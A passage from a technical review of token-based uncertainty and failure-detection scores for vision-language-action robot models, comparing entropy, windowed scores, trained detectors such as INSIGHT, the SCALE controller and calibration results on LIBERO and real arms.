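| Put on | π0 | 93 | 0.373 | 0.48 | 0.768 | 0.55 |
| Put on | SpatialVLA | 69 | 0.318 | 0.67 | 0.411 | 0.52 |

*The AUROC values are calculated from rounded figures. The one for SpatialVLA on "Put in" leaves out two low-quality successes. OpenVLA succeeded only nine times on "Put in" and six times on "Put on", too few for a useful correlation.*

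Token entropy correlates moderately or strongly with execution quality for SpatialVLA on all four tasks. For OpenVLA, it does so when the robot picks up an object but not when it moves one object near another. For π0, the correlation ranges from about zero to 0.373. Testing entropy only on SpatialVLA would not have revealed these weaker results.

For π0 on "Put on", the score based on the highest token probability had a correlation of −0.657, which means that rollouts the engineers rated higher tended to look more uncertain, the reverse of what a useful metric would show. Chance would almost never produce a correlation that large in 93 rollouts, though the original version of the study does not highlight it as significant. Entropy, which is computed from the same probabilities, had a correlation of +0.373 on those rollouts. The highest-probability score also had a positive correlation, +0.602,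 for π0 on "Pick up".

Velocity instability has the strongest correlation in the table, 0.833, partly because of how the labels were defined. The engineers gave credit for smooth movement without hesitation, and velocity instability measures how smooth the commands are. The score may be a good automatic substitute for the engineers' judgment, but the correlation doesn't establish that the score measures the model's uncertainty.

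The instability score also does little to detect failure. For π0 on "Pick up", it closely matches the engineers' ranking, but its AUROC for detecting failure is only 0.56, largely because high- and low-quality successes differ from failures in opposite directions. High-quality successes had much lower instability than failures (AUROC 0.90 for that group alone), but more than half of the successes were low quality, and those tended to have higher instability than failures (AUROC 0.34).

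One reason the metrics miss failures is that a motionless arm shows no instability, so it gets excellent scores. Valle and colleagues observed that many failed robots got stuck or collided with something early on, and that some never moved, perhaps because the model had not found the object. A robot that drops an apple twice and then succeeds scores worse than one that does nothing. The researchers suggest adding a check for minimal motion, which would catch the static robots but not those that move smoothly to the wrong place.

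A correlation between a score and quality among successes therefore does not show whether the score can detect failures. If good successes score 1, poor successes score 3 and failures score 0, the score ranks the successes perfectly by quality but has an AUROC of 0 for detecting failures. If every success scores 1 and every failure scores 2, the AUROC is 1, but the score contains no information about the quality of the successes. *SentryVLA* (2026), a later method for monitoring VLAs, reports correlation with performance and failure detection separately.

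Valle and colleagues conclude that most of the scores show promise for telling high-quality successes from failures, except with OpenVLA. The table supports a narrower claim, that a token score can detect robot failures well in a particular setting. A monitor on a working robot would also have to handle clumsy successes. With all successes included, entropy's best AUROC is 0.81, for SpatialVLA picking up objects, but it is only 0.54 when the same model has to move one object near another. Entropy's AUROC is below 0.5 in four of the ten combinations.

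## Does tracking uncertainty over time and by joint make the metrics work?

Valle and colleagues averaged each token score over the whole rollout, which can hide the moment when the robot went wrong. Two groups have tried to find those moments using the same kind of token probabilities. In simulation, scores based mainly on the worst few seconds separate OpenVLA's failures from its successes much better. Small networks trained on labelled π0-FAST rollouts also beat a fixed threshold on entropy. But part of the first gain may come from failed rollouts running longer, and much of the second probably comes from the labels rather than from tracking uncertainty over time.

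### How an average hides a short spike

Suppose a failed rollout lasts 300 steps. The token entropy is 0.5 at 290 of them and 3.0 at the other 10, when the gripper closes beside a mug instead of around it. The mean is

$$\frac{290 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 3.0}{300} = 0.583.$$

A successful rollout with a steady entropy of 0.6 has a higher mean than the failed rollout, so averaging ranks the success as more uncertain.

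Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, call this the "averaging trap". They ran OpenVLA 500 times on each of the four LIBERO suites, and used half the rollouts for tuning and half for testing. Their baseline averages the token entropy $H_{t,d}$ over all $T$ steps and all seven degrees of freedom:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{7T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{d=1}^{7} H_{t,d}.$$

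(OpenVLA's degrees of freedom describe the gripper's motion, not the arm's individual joints.)

The baseline's AUROC is 0.845 on Spatial, 0.542 on Object, 0.641 on Goal and 0.468 on LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 result is consistent with *SAFE*, which found that token scores performed near chance for OpenVLA on the same suite. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested thresholds on four token scores on that suite and found a balanced accuracy of 0.49 to 0.53. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

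Dilution should be worst in long rollouts, which fits the poor result on LIBERO-10, but it doesn't explain the gap between Spatial and Object. Both suites consist of single pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or a milk carton in a basket, yet the mean works well on one and hardly at all on the other.

The 0.845 on Spatial may also overstate how well the score detects failures. The calculation pools ten tasks on which OpenVLA's success rate ranges from 50% to 94%. If the model is less certain throughout the harder tasks, the score can rank rollouts well without detecting that any particular rollout has gone wrong.

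### Looking for the worst few seconds

If a rollout is scored by its highest single value instead of its average, one noisy step can determine the score. If the successful rollout above has a single harmless step with an entropy of 4.0, its maximum exceeds the failed rollout's 3.0. Tang and colleagues found that the overall maximum, the mean of the top 5% of values and a smooth approximation to the maximum all did worse than the plain mean. They attribute this to short, harmless spikes in successful rollouts.

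Their solution is to average over a short window and then take the highest of those averages. With $e_t$ for the mean entropy of the seven tokens at step $t$, and $w$ for the window length, the score is

$$S_{\text{window}} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1} e_k.$$

With a window of 50 steps, the failed rollout in the example scores $(40 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 3.0)/50 = 1.0$. The successful one scores 0.67 even with its noisy step, so the failed rollout now correctly scores higher.

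With a window of 70 steps, the AUROC rises to 0.908 on Spatial, 0.765 on Object, 0.837 on Goal and 0.699 on LIBERO-10. When Tang and colleagues varied the window on LIBERO-10, results improved up to about 50 steps and stayed flat until 90. Windows of 50 to 90 steps cover roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds of motion. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* also averages its score over a recent window, but to capture persistent disagreement instead of transient fluctuations. The two rationales differ less than they seem to, because the windows that worked for OpenVLA are rather long for detecting a spike.

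Rollout length is a more serious problem for the comparison. LIBERO failures usually run longer than successes, so they have more windows and more chances for one to score high. If failures were twice as long, random window scores would give an AUROC of about 0.67, and the actual window score reaches only 0.699 on LIBERO-10.

The mean has no such built-in advantage. Tang and colleagues don't describe cutting rollouts to a common length, as *SAFE* did, so rollout length may explain part or even most of the improvement from mean to window. The window with the highest entropy may come long after the mistake, while the robot is stuck until the time limit. Tang and colleagues propose using the score to stop a robot before it does irreversible damage, but they don't report how early in a rollout the score would cross its threshold.

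### Weighting by changes of direction and by degree of freedom

Tang and colleagues argue that uncertainty matters more when the arm is shaking or hesitating. They detect this from the commands. If the command $a_{t,d}$ has the opposite sign from the previous one, the entropy for that degree of freedom gets the weight $\alpha$, and otherwise it gets $1-\alpha$:

$$\tilde H_{t,d} = \begin{cases}\alpha\,H_{t,d} & \text{if the sign of } a_{t,d} \text{ differs from that of } a_{t-1,d},\\ (1-\alpha)\,H_{t,d} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

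With $\alpha = 0.9$, an entropy of 1.0 counts as 0.9 when the direction changes and as 0.1 when it doesn't. This weighting suits OpenVLA, which tends to shake around one position when it fails. But even a tremor of a hundredth of a millimetre counts as a full change of direction, and an abrupt slowdown doesn't count as a change.

The last addition is a separate weight $\beta_d$ for each degree of freedom, which turns the score into

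$$S_{\text{tuned}} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1}\;\sum_{d=1}^{7}\beta_d\,\tilde H_{k,d}.$$

Uncertainty about closing the gripper can then count for more than uncertainty about a sideways movement. Zollo and Zemel also treat the dimensions separately when they calibrate confidence. Bayesian optimisation chooses the window, $\alpha$ and the seven weights together. It fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far, uses it to pick the next setting, and keeps the setting with the highest AUROC on the tuning half. This takes under five minutes on one graphics card, but it requires rollouts labelled as successes or failures.

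| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean entropy | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Window maximum | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Direction weighting, no window | 0.847 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.508 |
| Window and direction weighting | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| All settings tuned on the same suite | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| All settings tuned on Spatial only | – | 0.780 | 0.819 | 0.715 |

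*AUROC on the test half of each suite, as reported by Tang and colleagues. The direction weighting in the third and fourth rows uses $\alpha = 0.9$.*

The window accounts for most of the improvement in every case. Direction weighting adds between 0.002 and 0.040 to the mean, and between 0.004 and 0.039 to the window score. Tuning clearly helps only on LIBERO-10, where it raises the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.838. That gain is harder to attribute to rollout length, because both scores take a maximum over the same rollouts.

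On Goal, tuning lowers the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.811. OpenVLA failed 119 of its 500 Goal rollouts, so the test half has about 60 failures, which gives an AUROC in this range a standard error of around 0.03. The drop may be due to chance, or to overfitting, since the optimiser adjusted nine numbers using a similarly small set of failures. Smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

### What the tuning chose

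The settings that the optimiser selected raise a different doubt:

| Suite | Window | $\alpha$ | Degrees of freedom with a weight above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 93 | 0.95 | Vertical motion, gripper |
| Object | 62 | 0.05 | Pitch, yaw, gripper |
| Goal | 72 | 0.05 | Pitch, gripper |
| LIBERO-10 | 100 | 0.95 | Sideways motion ($y$), vertical motion, gripper |

*The optimiser could choose weights from 1 to 10, windows from 10 to 100 and $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.95.*

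On Object and Goal, $\alpha$ is 0.05, so entropy during steady motion counts nineteen times as much as entropy during a change of direction. The method was designed to do the opposite. On Object, this setting did slightly better than the window score with $\alpha = 0.9$. So the results don't support the general claim that uncertainty is most informative when the arm is oscillating.

The gripper might explain some of this. Its weight is 10 on every suite, and if the open and close commands have opposite signs, its command changes sign whenever it opens or closes. This happens in normal grasping, without any shaking. A low $\alpha$ then emphasises uncertainty about the gripper while its command stays the same, which could include times when the gripper should have closed but didn't. Tang and colleagues don't test this.

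The high gripper weight is plausible because so many manipulation failures are failed grasps. It also agrees with *SAFE*, where the gripper accounted for most of the useful variance between sampled actions. A constant weight is still crude, however. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* points out that the gripper command doesn't matter while the robot moves with nothing in its hand. If demonstrators opened and closed the gripper at random during such movements, the model would learn to be uncertain about the command, but that uncertainty would be irrelevant to the task.

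Many of the chosen values also lie at the edge of the permitted range, including all four values of $\alpha$ and the window on LIBERO-10. A wider search might have found quite different settings.

Tang and colleagues checked for overfitting by applying the Spatial settings to the other three suites. The settings beat mean entropy on all three, which they take as evidence that the method learns general principles. In a harder test, against the untuned combination of window and direction weighting, the Spatial settings gain 0.008 on Object but lose 0.022 on Goal and 0.023 on LIBERO-10. The window seems to transfer between suites, and the tuned weights add little. All four suites also use the same simulator, and OpenVLA is the only robot model in the study.

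A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better decisions. Tang and colleagues chose a threshold on the tuning half and measured how many test rollouts it classified correctly. On LIBERO-10, this accuracy rose from 62.2% for mean entropy to 74.3% for the tuned score. On Object, it fell from 74.4% to 69.2%, although the AUROC had risen by 0.25. OpenVLA succeeds on 68% of the Object rollouts, so a detector that always predicted success would be almost as accurate as the tuned score.

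### INSIGHT: a network that reads the token scores

INSIGHT, by Karli and colleagues, replaces the hand-built formula with a trained network. Before each action chunk from π0-FAST, it decides whether the robot should carry out the chunk or ask for help. It computes the entropy, negative log-probability and two Dirichlet scores for every token, so a chunk of 30 tokens gives a 4-by-30 table. A small transformer turns this table into a help score between 0 and 1. The transformer has about 300,000 parameters, compared with billions in a typical VLA.

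The network needs labels, and Karli and colleagues tried two kinds. For step labels, an annotator looked at the image and the planned action, and marked the step as needing help if the action did not contribute to the task. They acknowledge that this is subjective. For rollout labels, they recorded only success or failure. A rollout label is cheap, but it doesn't identify the step that went wrong, so the training has to combine the step outputs $\ell_t$ into one value for the rollout:

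$$\tilde\ell = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_t e^{\lambda \ell_t}, \qquad \lambda = 6.$$

If the outputs at three steps are −2, −2 and 1, their mean is −1, but this formula gives 1.0, almost exactly the maximum. One step with a high output is therefore enough to make the network predict failure, which matches the assumption that a failed rollout contains at least one step where the robot should have asked for help.

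The experiments used a toy kitchen and a robot arm that was not in π0-FAST's original training data, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 17 kitchen tasks. They collected 160 rollouts of four of those tasks, such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot, and 469 more with moved or unfamiliar objects. They also collected 500 rollouts in simulation on LIBERO-10, using a separately fine-tuned π0-FAST.

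The baselines are thresholds on entropy and on perplexity. Conformal prediction sets each threshold so that the detector misses at most 20% of the cases that need help. In the table below, precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of cases needing help that set off an alarm.

| What the detector must identify | Rollouts | Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
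| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps that need help | Familiar | INSIGHT, step labels | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| | | INSIGHT, rollout labels | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.185 |
| | | Entropy threshold | 0.484 | 0.323 | 0.818 |
| | Shifted | INSIGHT, step labels | 0.686 | 0.728 | 0.427 |
| | | INSIGHT, rollout labels | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.096 |
| | | Entropy threshold | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.748 |
| Rollouts that fail | Familiar | INSIGHT, step labels | 0.756 | 0.642 | 0.957 |
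| | | INSIGHT, rollout labels | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| | | Entropy threshold | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| | Shifted | INSIGHT, step labels | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.909 |
| | | INSIGHT, rollout labels | 0.670 | 0.854 | 0.586 |
| | | Entropy threshold | 0.590 | 0.682 | 0.665 |

*Averages over ten train–test splits, from Karli and colleagues. The researchers set each entropy threshold with the same kind of label as the test uses. "Shifted" means moved or unfamiliar objects.*

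The first and third rows give the clearest comparison because the two detectors have nearly the same recall. The reported figures imply that about 27% of the steps needed help, or about 273 out of 1,000. The entropy threshold would flag about 690 of those 1,000 steps, of which about 223 needed help, while the trained network would flag about 270, of which about 214 needed help. Flagging steps at random would give a precision of 0.27, so entropy's 0.32 is only a little better than chance.

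The advantage shrinks when objects are moved or unfamiliar. The network's recall falls from 0.78 to 0.43, so it misses more than half of the steps that need help. Entropy's precision is 0.45, barely better than flagging steps at random, since about 43% of the steps in these rollouts needed help. The entropy threshold missed 25% of the cases, more than the 20% it was set to allow, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar scenes.

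Entropy does much better at the easier task of identifying which familiar rollouts fail, with an accuracy of 0.738. For this task, the baseline uses the highest step score in the rollout, which works a bit like a window maximum because each step score already summarises a whole action chunk. It comes close to INSIGHT's 0.756 and 0.812 without any trained network. With moved or unfamiliar objects, its accuracy is only 0.590, lower than the 0.631 that flagging every rollout would give, because 63.1% of them failed.

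Karli and colleagues treat accuracy and F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.5 as better than random guessing. That baseline is too low when one outcome is more common. Flagging every shifted rollout gives an F1 of 0.773 without using any information about them, and the entropy threshold set with step labels flagged them all.

The training labels also affect when alarms occur. In failed rollouts of about 15 steps, the network trained on step labels raised its first alarm at step 5.6 on average, compared with 6.9 for an entropy threshold and 7.9 for the network trained on rollout labels. It also interrupted successful rollouts more often, with 0.71 alarms per success compared with 0.12 for the network trained on rollout labels. Rollout length can't explain much of the result in the kitchen, because the alarm counts and rates imply that successes also lasted about 15 steps.

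Surprisingly, INSIGHT transferred to simulation. A network trained with step labels on all 629 kitchen rollouts predicted the outcome of LIBERO-10 rollouts with 0.820 accuracy, 0.848 precision and 0.724 recall. Training on only the 160 familiar rollouts reduced recall to 0.386. A network trained on LIBERO reached 0.936 accuracy.

The greater length of failed simulated rollouts may again have improved these figures, because one alarm is enough to flag a rollout. An alarm that went off at random on 3% of steps would flag 46% of 20-step rollouts and 78% of 50-step rollouts. Karli and colleagues don't describe a correction for length, and they report no entropy threshold for the simulated rollouts. The transfer is promising, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the token scores.

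### Does the gain come from the sequence or from the training?

Karli and colleagues conclude that uncertainty in VLAs is inherently temporal and that detectors have to model it over time. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling time, because INSIGHT differs from the entropy threshold in three ways at once. It uses four scores instead of one, keeps every token separate instead of combining them, and learns from labelled examples.

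The best network also doesn't track uncertainty over time in the ordinary sense. The version trained on step labels receives only the tokens of a single action chunk, with nothing from earlier chunks. Within the chunk, FAST orders tokens from low to high frequency rather than by time. The network may have learned patterns unrelated to time, such as that uncertainty in certain token positions matters more, or that troubled movements take more tokens.

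A logistic regression trained with the same labels on the chunk averages of the four scores would be a simple, useful control. If it performed as well as the transformer, the token sequence would be unnecessary. Karli and colleagues do not report this test.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* gives better evidence about whether training helps. It compares fixed rules, such as the average probability or entropy, with recurrent networks, which process a rollout step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. Both use only the model's token outputs. The comparison stops each rollout at the shortest length for its task, so neither method can use length to predict the outcome.

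| Robot model and setting | Best of five fixed rules | Network trained on the final outcome | Network with temporal-difference training | Network that reads hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.558 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.532 | 0.671 | 0.730 | 0.700 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.635 | 0.825 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

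*AUROC on tasks that the networks were not trained on, averaged over 21 splits. The last column is SAFE's recurrent detector.*

On LIBERO-10, training raises the AUROC by 0.17 for OpenVLA and 0.19 for π0-FAST. For OpenVLA, the token probabilities do slightly better than the hidden states. The token probabilities therefore contain information about failure, and simple averages score near chance partly because they discard it. This may not generalise, since even the best network in the table barely beats chance on the real Franka arm.

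The temporal-difference method comes from reinforcement learning. It pulls each prediction towards the one at the next step, and only the last towards the final outcome, instead of pulling them all towards the outcome. If the network predicts a 0.6 chance of success now and 0.3 one step later, training lowers the 0.6. The method adds 0.059 on the WidowX arm but only 0.004 for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, where nearly all the gain comes from training with labels, whatever the method.

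These networks still combine supervision with memory, but the same study provides some evidence about memory alone. Among detectors that read hidden states, simple networks without recurrent memory did better than recurrent ones on unseen tasks in four of six combinations of model and setting. Detectors may need less memory when they read hidden states instead of token scores, because hidden states are computed from the current image and can reveal how far the task has progressed. Still, the result does not support the general claim that a detector must follow a rollout through time.

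*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* provides evidence on the other side. Its method accounts for the many normal actions in a failed rollout. For example, a robot that has to place a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot correctly and fail only when it puts it down. *SAFE* mislabels the good grasp because it labels every step of such a rollout "failure". *Hide-and-Seek* instead trains a recurrent network so that the highest score in a failed rollout exceeds the highest score in a successful one by a margin. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score and trains the network to give a higher average score after that point than before it.

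Trained with only rollout labels, this method improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best alternative classifier. The alternatives were also trained on labelled failures, so supervision alone doesn't explain the gain. Identifying the relevant timesteps can help, at least for a detector that uses hidden states. No comparable experiment isolates this effect for token entropy.

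Trained detectors can transfer poorly. In *Temporal Difference Calibration*, the OpenVLA detector from LIBERO-10 had an AUROC of 0.537 when it monitored the same model on the WidowX arm. INSIGHT's detector transferred much better from a kitchen to a simulator, but that transfer was in the opposite direction and involved a different robot model and a different measure of success. A detector that learns from failures may need new labels for each new robot, while mean entropy needs none.

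### SCALE: changing what the robot does

A robot can also use token uncertainty without raising an alarm. Choi and colleagues, whose method SCALE appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, let it change how the model selects its actions and processes its camera images. They measure uncertainty by comparing the token distribution $p$ with two extremes. One, $q_{\text{low}}$, puts almost all its probability on the model's top token. The other, $q_{\text{high}}$, spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. The score is

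$$u = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{low}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{high}}),$$

which is high when $p$ is closer to the even spread.

Choi and colleagues say that this captures both the overall spread of the distribution and the model's commitment to its top choice. The algebra doesn't bear that out. The entropy of $p$ appears in both terms and cancels. If $q_{\text{low}}$ leaves a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ for all the other tokens together, what remains is very nearly

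$$u \approx (1-p_{\max})\,\ln\frac{|V|-1}{\varepsilon} - \ln|V|,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top token. The score doesn't depend on how the rest of the probability is distributed. For OpenVLA's 256 bins and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, it is $33.2\,(1-p_{\max}) - 5.5$, so it ranks tokens exactly as the top-token probability does.

SCALE uses $u$ in two places. The first is the sampling temperature, $\tau = T_0\,\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ maps $u$ to a value between 0 and 1. The model divides its logits by $\tau$ before it samples a token, so it almost always selects the top token when $\tau$ is near 0 and selects other tokens more often when $\tau$ is higher. With $T_0 = 1$, the temperature is 0.10 when the top token has a probability of 0.9, 0.75 at 0.8 and 0.99 at 0.7. Most of the rise from near 0 to near 1 therefore happens around a top-token probability of about 0.83.

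The second use is visual attention. SCALE averages $u$ over the tokens of a step and compares it with a running average of recent steps. If uncertainty has risen by $\Delta u$, the image encoder divides its attention scores at the next step by an extra factor

$$\gamma = 2^{\tanh(\Delta u)}.$$

A factor above 1 spreads attention over more of the image, and a factor below 1 concentrates it. In one example, OpenVLA was attending to a microwave door when its uncertainty rose. SCALE widened the model's attention to include the mug it was supposed to pick up, and the model then completed the task.

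SCALE needs only one pass through the network. It raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-10 from 52.7% to 63.3%, and its average over the four LIBERO suites from 75.7% to 81.5%. On a real arm, with 24 rollouts per task, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 36.1% to 55.6% on familiar tasks and from 22.9% to 39.6% on unfamiliar ones. π0-FAST also improved, from 72.2% to 86.1% on familiar tasks and from 43.8% to 56.3% on unfamiliar ones. However, on a version of LIBERO-10 in which objects swap positions, OpenVLA's success rate was 0% with and without SCALE.

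### Why better control does not prove better failure detection

It would be natural to read these gains as evidence that SCALE's score measures uncertainty better than entropy does. Choi and colleagues put other scores into the same procedure, with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10:

| How OpenVLA selects its actions | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Always the top token | 52.7% |
| Sampling at a fixed temperature of 1 | 54.7% |
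| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 55.2% |
| SCALE's procedure with entropy | 55.4% |
| SCALE's procedure with top-token probability | 56.0% |
| SCALE's procedure with Gini impurity | 57.8% |
| SCALE with its own score | 63.3% |

*Gini impurity is the measure that Valle and colleagues call DeepGini.*

Entropy does only slightly better than sampling that ignores uncertainty. So trying alternatives to the top token can raise the success rate even if the robot doesn't try them at the right moments.

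SCALE's score and the top-token probability contain the same information on different scales, yet their results differ by 7.3 points. If the average top-token probability falls by 0.03 from its recent level, SCALE's score rises by about 1, and the attention factor is 1.69. Putting $1-p_{\max}$ into the same formula gives a factor of 1.02, which has almost no effect. The procedure's settings were also chosen on LIBERO-10 with SCALE's score. Raising the limit on the attention factor from 2 to 3 lowers SCALE's success rate to 39.8%, well below the unmodified model's, although the uncertainty score is the same. The success rate therefore measures the controller's response at least as much as the uncertainty score.

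Better control can make failure detection worse. Suppose 50 of 100 rollouts fail, 25 with high uncertainty and 25 with low, and every success has low uncertainty. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.75. If a controller then makes the 25 high-uncertainty rollouts succeed, the success rate rises from 50% to 75%, but their scores stay high because the model was still uncertain during the rollout. The 25 remaining failures all have low uncertainty, while a third of the successes have high uncertainty, so the AUROC falls to 0.33.

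Choi and colleagues don't report an AUROC, and they state that their score is meant to measure the model's conviction, not whether it is correct. Their closest test of failure detection compares average top-token probability with outcome in 6,000 OpenVLA rollouts. Rollouts with the lowest averages succeeded much less often. But the comparison pools all four LIBERO suites, and OpenVLA completes 86.2% of the Spatial tasks and only 52.7% of the LIBERO-10 tasks. If the model is generally less confident on LIBERO-10, low confidence would identify the harder suite, even if it could not predict which of two attempts at the same task would fail.

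## Does action-token confidence match the chance of completing the task?

To detect failures, a score only has to rank rollouts by how likely they are to succeed, but a stated chance of success also has to be calibrated. Zollo and Zemel tested the calibration of action-token probabilities and found that, before the first movement, the error ranged from about 5 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model and the tasks. Even where the error was small, the confidence was a worse forecast than the success rate of the whole task suite. A network trained on the outcomes of earlier rollouts can turn token probabilities into better forecasts, though not in every setting.

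### Why the two can differ

For a model with one token per degree of freedom, the confidence at step $t$ is the average probability of the selected tokens,

$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)},$$

where $p_{t,k}^{(d)}$ is the probability of token $k$ for degree of freedom $d$. This number concerns the next action. The outcome $Y$ that it has to predict concerns the whole task.

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug to a shelf, and its model assigns an average probability of 0.95 to the action tokens it chooses. The mug slips out of the gripper and breaks. In the next image, the gripper is still closed and halfway to the shelf, much as in the demonstrations, so the model again assigns an average of 0.95 to the tokens that move the gripper towards the shelf. The chance of completing the task has dropped to 0, but the confidence has not changed. The 0.95 might still be a good estimate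 of how often a demonstrator would choose those tokens in a similar-looking scene.

A model can also have low confidence when it is likely to complete the task, because some choices don't affect the outcome, such as a gripper command while the hand is empty. In a two-step example from *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, a model that copies a perfect demonstrator succeeds every time, yet its confidence at the second step is 0.5 because the demonstrator chooses its action at random there.

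Token confidence may still be related to the chance of success. Zollo and Zemel argue that a robot in a familiar situation is more likely to succeed and also assigns higher probabilities to its actions. They use token confidence as a stand-in for the chance of success and test how well the two match.

### Confidence before the first movement

The study covers the VLAs OpenVLA, UniVLA, MolmoAct and NORA. MolmoAct can use several tokens for each degree of freedom, while NORA's tokens mix degrees of freedom, as FAST tokens do. In every case, Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the selected tokens. They ran each model on the four LIBERO suites and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites, giving 22 model-suite combinations with 500 trials each. All the models had extra training on LIBERO.

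| Model | Suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| | Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| | Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct | Spatial | 86.0% | 0.113 | 0.134 | 0.120 |
| | Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
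| | Goal | 84.6% | 0.129 | 0.146 | 0.130 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 77.2% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| | Object | 96.2% | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| | Goal | 95.8% | 0.116 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| | LIBERO-10 | 93.2% | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.063 |
| NORA | Spatial | 89.4% | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| | Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| | Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
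| | LIBERO-10 | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |

*Results from Zollo and Zemel, except for the last column, which is $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$. Lower is better for the ECE and Brier scores.*

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tend to have lower calibration errors on suites where they succeed more often. UniVLA and NORA show no clear trend. NORA's worst error, 0.210, is on the suite where it succeeds 96% of the time. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because confidence can't exceed 100% and overconfidence can therefore account for at most 0.04 of it.

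Zollo and Zemel suggest that the difference comes from how the models represent actions as tokens. OpenVLA and MolmoAct are trained directly to assign high probability to the right motion in each degree of freedom, whereas UniVLA and NORA use latent or compressed codes. That is possible, but the four models differ in many other ways, and there are results from only four suites for each.

Part of the pattern may arise simply because a model's confidence stays about the same across suites while its success rate changes. If a model's confidence stays near 0.9, its calibration error grows as its success rate falls below 90%. A model whose confidence stays near 0.8 will look badly calibrated at both 96% and 67% success. Zollo and Zemel compared average confidence with the success rate on each suite and found that how closely the two match explains only part of the pattern.

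The smallest errors in the table are also close to what chance alone would produce. Zollo and Zemel sort the 500 trials into 12 bins of about 42. With a true success rate of 88%, the observed rate in a bin of that size will typically be off by 4 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated score could have an ECE of about 0.04, and OpenVLA's 0.060 on Object is not far above that.

### Low calibration error does not identify failures

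Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 100 trials. If its confidence is 0.9 in every trial, the ECE is 0, but the confidence can't distinguish failures from successes. If its confidence is instead 0.7 before each failure and 0.8 before each success, the ECE worsens to 0.25, but a threshold of 0.75 identifies all ten failures.

With $\eta(C)$ for the success rate among trials with confidence $C$, the Brier score splits into two parts:

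$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-Y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\eta(C))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(C)\,(1-\eta(C))\bigr].$$

The first part measures calibration. The second part is small only if the confidence score separates the trials into groups that mostly succeed and groups that mostly fail. In the example, the constant report of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.090, and the badly calibrated report has a Brier score of 0.085.

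Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, tested a constant confidence score on π0.5, a robot model that generates continuous actions. The score was set to the success rate from a separate set of rollouts. It had the lowest ECE of the four methods compared, 0.017, but its AUROC for detecting failures was 0.500. A method that uses the model's internal vectors had a higher ECE, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876.

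The last column of the table above shows the same test for token confidence. In all 16 rows, always predicting the suite's success rate gives a better Brier score than using the model's confidence, and the same holds for the six results with compressed models. Unlike token confidence, this constant prediction requires knowing the success rate, but a few dozen trial runs would give a decent estimate.

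Zollo and Zemel made a comparison that needs no outcomes. They replaced the confidence in every trial with the model's average confidence on that suite, which removes any information about individual trials. The Brier scores generally changed little. For UniVLA and NORA, the published figures imply that the constant was better on all four suites. (The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and success rate, so the constant's Brier score is at most $p(1-p)+\mathrm{ECE}^2$. For UniVLA on Spatial that is 0.053, against 0.064 for the actual confidence.)

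The confidence may still contain information about individual trials. A score can rank trials usefully and still do worse than a constant prediction if its values are too high or too low. Zollo and Zemel don't report an AUROC, which would measure the ranking, so their results don't show whether it is useful. The near-chance AUROCs in *SAFE* give some reason to doubt that it is.

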